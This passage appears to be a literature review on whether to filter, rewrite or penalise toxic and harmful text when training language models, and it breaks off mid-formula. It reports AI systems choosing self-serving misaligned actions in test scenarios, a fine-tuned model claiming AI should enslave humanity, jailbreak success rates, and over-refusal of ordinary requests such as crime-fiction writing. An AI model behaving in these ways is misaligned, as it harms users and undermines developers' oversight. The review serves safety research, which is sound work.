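A model pretrained without toxic text may fail to recognize it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* with 1.5-billion-parameter models. They used Perspective API to remove documents above a chosen toxicity score from the Pile and from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text in four test sets, and also measured how often it generated toxic text.

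The strictest filter, at a score of 0.3, removed 39% of C4. Toxic generation fell by 52% relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data, and accuracy at identifying toxicity fell by 5%. A filter at 0.5 removed 24% of the documents, cut toxic generation by 35%, and lowered identification accuracy by 1.8%. Almost all of the drop in accuracy under the strictest filter was on two rounds of DynaHate, a dataset of adversarial examples of hate speech. On the harder round, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell by less than a point.

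These models were all fine-tuned on labelled toxic examples, but this did not fully make up for what the filter had removed. The loss was small under a moderate filter, though, and it matters less to a developer who trains a separate detector.

Toxicity filtering also hurt question answering on subjects unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% on average at the strictest setting. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data may be the cause. But in their quality-filter experiments, removing 54% of C4 as low-quality text raised the same average by 0.7%, so the loss of data is less likely to be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that toxic documents contain a lot of good writing. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also ranked among the highest-quality sources, so a toxicity filter removes novels as well as abusive text.

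Longpre and colleagues also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Toxicity identification improved by 1.4% and question answering by 1.7%, but toxic generation rose by 16%. They recommend this filter to developers who mainly want a model that recognises toxicity.

Developers may be able to avoid this tradeoff. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) leave harmful tokens in the model's context but don't reward the model for predicting them. They do reward it for predicting the harmless tokens that follow, which it can't do well without making some sense of the harmful passage. Models trained this way became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it, so a model can get at least some of the benefit of harmful text without learning to generate it.

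### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make a stronger claim, that toxic pretraining data can make the finished model less toxic. Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

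E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length one. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, suppressing toxicity damages the useful thing too.

They first tested this in a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but became less entangled as its share of the data grew. They then trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points.

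To see how well each model represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model, but more heads reached high accuracy, and those heads matter most for the next step.

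That step was steering, which shifts the activations of chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths and scored the output with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model.

| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
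|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at almost the same loss. The lowest toxicity scores in the table came with a large rise in loss, so at high strength it is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings likely to draw toxic continuations.

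Toxicity under steering fell as 4chan's share rose to 10%, then began to climb again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues expect developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment rather than treat 10% as a general rule. Their design also has a confound, because the clean text stayed constant and models with more 4chan data therefore trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

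For a developer deciding what to do with flagged responses, the results after ordinary fine-tuning matter more than the steering results. After SFT, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data was only slightly less toxic on ToxiGen than the one pretrained on clean data, scoring 37.6 against 39.3. After DPO, the difference was much larger, at 27.5 against 38.9 on ToxiGen and 13.0 against 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts. This suggests that DPO reduces toxicity more when pretraining included some toxic text, possibly because DPO can push a model away from toxicity more precisely when the model represents it as something distinct. But the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, so the experiment doesn't test the use of flagged responses as negatives.

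The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. An automated attack got harmful answers from the clean model on 80% of 200 prompts and from the 10% 4chan model on 82%. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts between the two models.

### Rewritten pages, refusals and harm tags

*Safety Pretraining* studies harmful requests rather than toxic language. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scored each web page for harm from 0 to 5. After pretraining, they instruction-tuned every model on data that included safety examples, and all the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. After this last stage, Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

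The model pretrained on raw data complied with 38.8% of the requests. Pretraining only on pages with a score of 0 raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of pages with scores of 1 to 3 lowered it to 33.6%, and then adding dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%. The last addition, "moral education", turned those dialogues into articles explaining why the behaviour was wrong and lowered the rate to 20.0%.

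Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The 5-point rise under filtering is consistent with that, but keeping only the safest pages also makes the corpus smaller and narrower, which could itself make safety training less durable.

The larger improvements came from new text that explains harm or refuses to help with it. This supports rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them more clearly than it supports keeping the originals. Because each step built on the one before, the ablation can't show how much adding refusals to raw data would have helped.

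Maini and colleagues got the lowest rate, about 8%, by adding harm tags at random positions in each harmful passage, amounting to 5% of its length. They steered the model away from the tag with a method called SafeBeam, which considers several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. The model's own predictions of the tag therefore serve to detect harm, an ability it could not have developed without reading the harmful pages.

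When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, to a model with standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%. The timing of the tags may not explain the whole gap, because the 8% rate came from the full recipe, which also includes rewritten pages and refusals.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when these measures started during pretraining. The model was safest under SafeBeam when they started at the beginning, but safest under ordinary generation when they started partway through. Starting early seems to help most when the developer also uses the tags to choose the output. Otherwise, training on some unmodified text first does no harm and may help.

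### Documents about well-behaved AI

Filtering did better in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), though adding good examples worked better still. The flagged text was discussion of AI, including fiction about murderous computers and technical papers on deceptive systems. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on many such accounts would act like the AIs in them when told that it is an AI assistant.

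The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove 9.3% of the web documents and replaced them by resampling from the rest. For two other models, they kept the full corpus and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

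Each test scenario offered two actions, and the misaligned one served the AI's own interests at the expense of its developers' aims. Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The rate was 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI and 51% for the model trained with documents about misbehaving AI.

Those questions had matching synthetic documents, so the models had trained on related material. On a second set without matching documents, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered one and 6% for the one with good examples. The documents about misbehaving AI made no difference on that set.

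Combining the filter with the good examples worked about as well as the good examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had not learned about such situations. Their good examples often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. Like a preference pair, such a document contains both a bad option and a better one, but training raises the probability of the whole text, including the part where the AI contemplates deception.

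The differences persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues connect this with the 4chan result, since in both cases bad text in pretraining may have given later training a clearer target.

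Adding the good examples lowered average scores across seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, and filtering lowered them by about 1 point. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, which measure a model's answers about what it would do, and from one training run per condition. Tice and colleagues still think filtering could be useful for removing technical material, such as accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, and especially harmful examples of model behaviour.

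### What carries over to fine-tuning

Developers still filter data, even for very large models. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a 501-billion-parameter model that the company Reflection pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of filtered text. For safety fine-tuning, the team generated several candidate answers to each request, and an AI judge discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The team did not use the discarded answers as negatives at this stage.

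But the team did keep some harmful text as context. In some training conversations, the assistant has already given harmful material in earlier turns, and the model trains only on the final turn, where the assistant recovers and refuses. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues do something similar in pretraining. A developer can easily apply this method to a flagged response by putting the response in the conversation history and training on a safe reply to the next message.

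The objection that filtering leaves a model without knowledge of harm applies poorly to fine-tuning data. Most models have already been trained on plenty of toxic and dangerous text before fine-tuning starts, even when the developer filtered the pretraining corpus, because filters miss things. Deleting a few thousand flagged responses from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what the model learned from that text. The losses that Longpre and colleagues measured came from removing far more, up to 39% of the pretraining data.

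It is less clear how much timing matters. Korbak and colleagues switched standard models partway through training to methods that use the scores. On personal data, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, while the best runs that switched later scored 0.0018 with half the tokens left and 0.0023 with a tenth left. Even a tenth of the training tokens is far more than most developers use for fine-tuning.

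Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only in the final 1% of training. After fine-tuning, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples had been present throughout. The two experiments differ in size and in what they measured, but one plausible reading is that a late stage of training can teach a new behaviour more easily than it can suppress an old one. If so, training on preference pairs would teach the safe response more easily than it would suppress the harmful one.

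These results may not hold for larger models. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data, which would make late penalties less effective at the scale of Beam. Larger models also have more dimensions for representing concepts separately, so the extra toxic text that helped a model with a billion parameters might be unnecessary.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results is that most of the experiments kept harmful text without using it as a negative example. The 4chan models learned to predict it, and conditional training and harm tags taught models to predict it under a label. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues kept it in the input but did not train their models to predict it. Only unlikelihood training pushed a model away from flagged text, in one study of very small models. The results were excellent on toxicity and poor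 on personal data, and the training badly reduced language ability where the flags were too broad. These experiments give developers a reason to include some harmful text in a model's input, but very little evidence on whether to penalise the model for producing that text.

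## Fine-tuning experiments that delete or rewrite flagged examples

Some toxic text in pretraining may make a model easier to detoxify later. Harmful responses in fine-tuning data are more dangerous, because a few thousand bad answers on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on subjects the data never mention. This is a strong reason for developers to delete flagged responses or replace them with better ones, rather than keep them as ordinary positive targets.

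### When harmful responses stay as targets

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of these answers, the model said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice.

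Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code when the prompt gave a harmless reason for requesting the code, such as a security class. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a later benchmark of eight open models, found that the two newest were the least susceptible,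 but newer models were not consistently safer across the group.

Good pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models trained on each of the four pretraining mixtures that Tice and colleagues tested became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the model that was least misaligned beforehand.

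Training on safe answers can reverse the damage from harmful ones, but it is unclear how easily. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Differences in length could also distort the results of other experiments that replace harmful answers with safe ones.

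### Deleting examples by their effect on the model

Removing the responses that a content classifier flags leaves in much of the data that makes models less safe. Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction datasets, consist almost entirely of harmless requests and answers, but fine-tuning on either can still make a model much more willing to help with harmful requests.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, found that a model fine-tuned on such data can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but has become more compliant in general. Their filter looks for the examples most responsible. It starts with 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtracting the model's average internal activations on the refusals from those on the harmful answers gives a direction, v, that represents compliance. Each example in the fine-tuning set then gets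 the score

s = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the average activation for the dataset's answer and h(y) is that for the model's own answer to the same prompt. (To save computation, they estimate h(y) from the last token of the prompt.) A high score means that the example would pull the model toward compliance.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset and deleted the 20% with the highest scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest and measured how often it gave harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests.

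| Fine-tuning data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Alpaca, unfiltered | 61.8% | 47.5% | 34.5% |
| Alpaca, riskiest 20% deleted | 32.5% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Dolly, unfiltered | 80.5% | 80.0% | 59.7% |
| Dolly, riskiest 20% deleted | 47.0% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

Deletion prevented much of the damage, but on DirectHarm4 the model still gave harmful answers three to four times as often as before fine-tuning. The comparison has no control that deletes a random 20% of the data, but GradSafe, a rival filter, deleted the same share of Alpaca and lowered the DirectHarm4 rate only to 58.3%, so having less data explains little of the improvement.

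Zhang and colleagues compared DataShield with a content classifier, Llama Guard 3, by fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that each ranked safest. With Dolly, the DirectHarm4 rate was 3.3% for DataShield's selection and 21.5% for 1,000 random examples. Llama Guard's selection was worse than random, at 55.3%. With Alpaca, Llama Guard's selection did better than random examples, at 18.8% against 26.3%, but DataShield's gave 0.8%.

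The study measured safety but not capability, which is a serious gap because filtering out the riskiest examples may make an assistant safer but worse at conversation. The riskiest Dolly examples were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, including a reflection on the joys and frustrations of being a parent. The safest were tasks such as classification and extracting facts from a passage.

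In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did measure capability, and they used a much larger dataset. With a small model, they computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and for each of 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then deleted the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses. As an alternative, they filtered by content, deleting the 20% of examples that an 8-billion-parameter language model scored as least safe.

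Four models were each trained three times on each version of the data. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% deleted | Content judge's 20% deleted | Gradient filter's 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
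| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker by 3 to 7 points. This attack approaches the harmful request over several harmless-looking turns. On six capability tests, the 8-billion-parameter model lost at most 1 point and gained more than 1 point on two. Its over-refusal rate fell from 68.6% to 66.5%, whereas the content judge's filter raised it to 73.5%.

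Deleting more data did not always lower the attack success rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate under the gradient filter fell steadily to 30.3% as the deleted share rose to 20%, then returned to 39.0% at 40%. Under the content judge, it was lowest, at 35.0%, with 10% deleted, and rose to 43.0% at 40%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge had already removed the harmful examples and begun to remove ones that support safety.

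The contents of the deleted data fit that explanation. Tulu 3's WildJailbreak subset includes refusals of harmful requests. The gradient filter deleted 39% of this subset and the judge deleted 33%. One deleted example was a one-sentence refusal to help share illegal pornography. The judge scores the prompt and response together, so it can give a good refusal a low score because of the request, and this kind of filtering removes safety training data along with harmful text.

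Gradients may be less useful for predicting emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of the harmful answers that misaligned models gave. In a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored as more similar to those answers than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, and in a misaligned Qwen model 60.4% of the time. Before the insecure-code training, the figures were closer to the 50% expected by chance, at 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen.

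A language model can also catch such data in advance. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, use one model to inspect a dataset and rate how strongly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then estimates the chance that fine-tuning will make each of 16 failures, such as flattery or deception, more common. To filter a dataset, they give the forecast to a classifier, which reads each example and deletes those that show the predicted behaviour. They repeat this until the predicted risk of each failure is no higher than it is for harmless data.

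Chen and colleagues tested the forecast-based filter on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a general conversation dataset, all of which had already passed content moderation. They measured the increase in misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning. The filter led to the smallest increase on all four models tested, though on one it tied with the same kind of classifier used without the forecast. Deleting a random half of the data led to the largest increase on three of the four. But results were mixed when they randomly deleted the same number of examples as the filter had, so some of its apparent benefit could come from the amount deleted.

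In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the forecast-based filter, 0.12 with the plain classifier and 0.13 with no filter. The error bars for the forecast-based filter and no filter overlapped. These comparisons measured only misalignment, so they don't show how filtering affected capability. For now, they are much weaker evidence for deletion than the Tulu 3 experiment.

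### Replacing the answer and keeping the prompt

Deleting a whole record removes the prompt as well as the harmful answer. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tested whether losing the prompt matters. They had a chat model write safety-related requests and answer them, then used a separate safety classifier to flag the unsafe answers, typically fewer than 10% of the total. They either excluded the flagged records or rewrote the answers to be safe. They then fine-tuned on each of five ordinary tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, with the safety data making up 10% of the examples.

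The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on four safety test sets, averaged over the five tasks.

| Safety data added to the task | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe answers left in | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| Unsafe answers excluded | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

For Llama 3, exclusion lowered the rate by 1 point and revision lowered it by more than 5. Compared with exclusion, revision lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 1.9 points, and accuracy on the other four tasks differed by less than half a point. Choosing between exclusion and revision made little difference for OLMo 2 because the model was already very safe.

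Fang and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of the flagged prompts. If the model already refuses a request, training it on another refusal changes it little. A prompt that the model answered harmfully shows where its safety training failed, and removing that prompt leaves the failure uncorrected.

The size of the gap depends partly on the sampling. When Fang and colleagues had enough difficult prompts, they made these half of the safety data, several times their natural share. A developer who corrected flagged answers in place would train on far fewer difficult prompts and might see a smaller benefit. More safety data is not always better. When its share rose from 10% to 30% in training on school mathematics, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test set rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

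Revision may also teach a model to refuse too much. One prompt that Llama 3 wrote for itself asked for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and Fang and colleagues count the model's willingness to help as a failure. Their tests measure harmful answers and task accuracy, so they would not detect a model that refuses to help novelists.

The quality of the replacement text matters as well. When Fang and colleagues used BeaverTails as the safety data, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose to 31.6%, five times the rate with no safety data. They attribute the increase to noisy or low-quality examples. Unlike deletion, revision therefore needs a reliable source of safe answers. In pretraining, too, rewriting harmful web pages worked better than filtering them out.

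### Examples that give no reason for deletion

Some fine-tuning datasets contain almost nothing to flag. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in context. One dataset recommended choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. Another encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. A third gave factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs. An AI judge checked each set of 1,000 examples, and Bakman and colleagues removed those it flagged as misaligned, generally less than 1%.

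The models then answered similar questions in settings where the same behaviour would be wrong. After training on animal breeding, they gave misaligned answers to 29–51% of questions about gender equality among people, up from 0.6–3.4%. After training on research data, misaligned answers about users' privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%. Answers about physical safety also got worse, though by less in the Llama models, which had done poorly on these questions from the start.

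Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. It is much narrower than emergent misalignment and barely showed up on the questions researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. They think it happens because the model represents the training and test questions in similar ways, so an update for one also shifts its response to the other. The internal directions behind the three failures were nearly unrelated, so a filter that scores examples along a single direction, as DataShield does, would probably miss at least some of them.

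The test questions deliberately resembled the training questions, which makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Rewording the privacy questions reduced misaligned answers but left them well above the original rate. The problem also occurs with existing data. Bakman and colleagues selected 391 Dolly examples that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples when asked questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid.

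Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with the privacy failure, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to about its original rate. As in GR-SAP, safe answers worked when they were attached to the prompts that the model was getting wrong. The flagged responses in GR-SAP showed which prompts those were, but nothing in the training data does so here, so a developer has to test the fine-tuned model in many contexts to find out which answers to write.

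## Fine-tuning experiments that penalise harmful responses without a paired answer

Deleting or rewriting a harmful response prevents the model from learning harm from it, but neither steers the model away from harm. A developer can do that even without a better answer to the same prompt. One way is to fine-tune the model to make the harmful response less probable. Another is to train a separate model on harmful text and steer the main model away from outputs to which the separate model assigns high probability.

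Many experiments with these methods compare a model before and after training. This can show that a method reduces harm, but not that keeping the negatives was better than deleting them, because the training usually includes good examples too. To test whether keeping them helps, researchers need to train another model on the same good examples without the negatives.

### Insults and contradictions in early chatbots

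He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tried to stop small recurrent networks from insulting people. They wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would make a trained chatbot produce each one. A sentence counted as a hit if the search found an input that made its words more probable than those of a typical human reply. They then applied gradient ascent to each hit until it no longer met this criterion, while also training on ordinary dialogue. In a second version, they added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases of the malicious sentences.

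The table gives hit rates on a separate list of 500 similar sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Dialogue data | Hit rate before | After | After, with paraphrases | Perplexity before | Perplexity after, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 12.6% | 2% | 0% | 59.5 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% | 70.8 | 74.1 |

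The penalty also affected sentences outside the training list, and its effect spread further when the negatives were more varied. It sometimes made common words from the insults improbable in normal conversation, so He and Glass exempted "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the marker that ends a sentence. In "i hate you", they penalised only "hate". The experiment has no condition in which the insults were deleted, and could hardly have one, because the researchers wrote the insults themselves instead of finding them in a dataset.

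Exempting common words won't help when the harm lies in how a reply relates to the conversation. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) studied one such problem, replies that contradict an earlier statement, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They fine-tuned a dialogue model with unlikelihood training on about 110,000 contradictions and ordinary training on consistent replies. Given a contradiction and an unrelated but consistent reply, the original model assigned the consistent one a higher probability only 18% of the time, compared with 78% after fine-tuning. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

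The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker said they disliked running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after a speaker said they liked it, so the model had not simply learned to avoid certain phrases. This is encouraging for responses such as the password-reset steps, whose harm also depends on context. However, fine-tuning also included consistent replies that the original model had not trained on, and some of the improvement may have come from them. Li and colleagues did not train a model on those replies alone, and none of their negatives were harmful.

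### Controlling what replaces the penalised text

Unlikelihood training leaves open what should replace a bad token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, nominate a replacement. For each token of a negative example, their method, CRINGE, samples an alternative from the model's own most probable tokens (the top five in their safety experiments). The loss is

L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

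where s⁻ is the model's score for the bad token and s⁺ its score for the alternative. A training step pushes the two scores apart by equal amounts, in proportion to p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ and p⁺ are the two tokens' probabilities. The push is therefore strong when the model prefers the bad token and close to zero when the bad token is already rare by comparison.

CRINGE's weakness is that the alternative comes from the model itself, so it can also be harmful. In the four-reply example, the compliant model gave harmful answer A a probability of 0.15, harmful answer B 0.60 and the refusal 0.20. If each reply were a single token, CRINGE would contrast A with B about 71% of the time, and so would usually make B more probable. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to generate reasonable alternatives.

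The CRINGE experiments used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, and safe and unsafe examples from Wikipedia comments and two dialogue datasets. A classifier then evaluated the model's replies to toxic prompts. F1 measured the word overlap between the model's replies in ordinary conversation and human replies.

| Method | Safe replies, main classifier | Safe replies, Perspective API | F1 |
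|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | not reported | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1% | not reported | 15.5 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | not reported | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

In the iterated version, the trained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the model is trained again on the enlarged dataset. The same classifier judged the final replies, so the 99.9% figure would be suspect on its own, but the Perspective API figure is consistent with it. Safe replies could still be strange, as when the iterated model answered a string of abuse with sympathy and then asked whether the user had any pets.

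Of these methods, the reranker, FUDGE and PACER are the closest to filtering, but they filter the chatbot's outputs, not its training data. Each uses a separate classifier to choose among candidate replies or to adjust them token by token, and leaves the chatbot unchanged. Director builds a classifier into the chatbot itself. CRINGE and Director had better results, which suggests that negatives are more useful for training the chatbot than for training a separate classifier, although both models also trained on the safe examples. Adolphs and colleagues did not report a model trained on the safe examples alone, so it is unclear how much the unsafe ones contributed.

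A more cautious aim is to remove the bad token and leave everything else as it was. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, define the result they want at each position before training. If flagged tokens have a total probability of P there, their target is

p_new(x) = 0 for a flagged token, and p_old(x)/(1 − P) for any other

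Training then moves the model toward this distribution. Where nothing is flagged, the target is the original distribution, which discourages drift elsewhere.

When only A is flagged among the compliant model's four replies, the target gives the refusal a probability of 0.24, B 0.71 and other replies 0.06. The total probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.75 to 0.71, whereas one step of gradient ascent raised it to 0.80. This is a small gain in safety, and B still becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem, noting that similar bad words which nobody flagged can become more common. They point out that a developer can add new negatives later in any order, since setting one token to zero doesn't interfere with setting another.

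Their toxicity experiment used T5, a 220-million-parameter model, fine-tuned to reply to online comments. A classifier marked toxic spans in the model's own replies. The table compares versions of each method that cut the toxicity rate by at least three quarters. BLEU measures overlap with the original model's replies on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the number of replies with obvious faults in a test set of roughly 20,000.

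| Method | Toxic replies | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training, most similar version | 1.9% | 61.1 | 33 | 3 |
| Targeted negative training, least toxic version | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

Both older penalties were combined with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens. Without it, the model produced only broken text after a few steps. The new method's advantage was smaller in tests on invented facts in news summaries, which used a model with a billion parameters. It preserved more of the original behaviour than the older penalties for reductions in these errors of up to 50%, but larger reductions were difficult to achieve with it. The older penalties reduced the errors further but produced more broken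 text. The toxicity labels were also rough, as the span classifier had an F1 score of only 66 on its own test set.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with deletion only for invented facts. The original T5 summariser invented facts in 21.3% of its summaries. Fine-tuning it further on a dataset without the faulty summaries lowered this to 13.6%, and training again from the start on that dataset lowered it to 9.4%. Targeted negative training lowered it to 3.7%, and its summaries were slightly closer to the original model's than those of either model trained with deletion. Unlikelihood training did about as well, at 3.4%, but produced more stray question marks.

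This is good evidence for penalising errors over merely deleting them, but the two methods were applied to different kinds of errors. Deletion removed faulty summaries written by people, whereas the penalties acted on the model's own mistakes. Such on-policy negatives show where a particular model goes wrong, and in Zhang and colleagues' toxicity experiment, every method made more precise changes with them than with comments from outside. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a penalty from the benefit of better-chosen examples. Deletion can also weaken a model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on detoxified data made models worse at predicting text, especially text that mentions minority groups.

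### Human negatives against the model's own samples

Targeted negative training requires someone to mark the offending words. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, need only a label on the whole response. They distrust the chosen half of safety preference pairs, which can itself be harmful, and discard it. In its place they put answers from the model they are training. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), uses the loss

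L = −log σ((β/K) Σ log(π(yᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ)) − α log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

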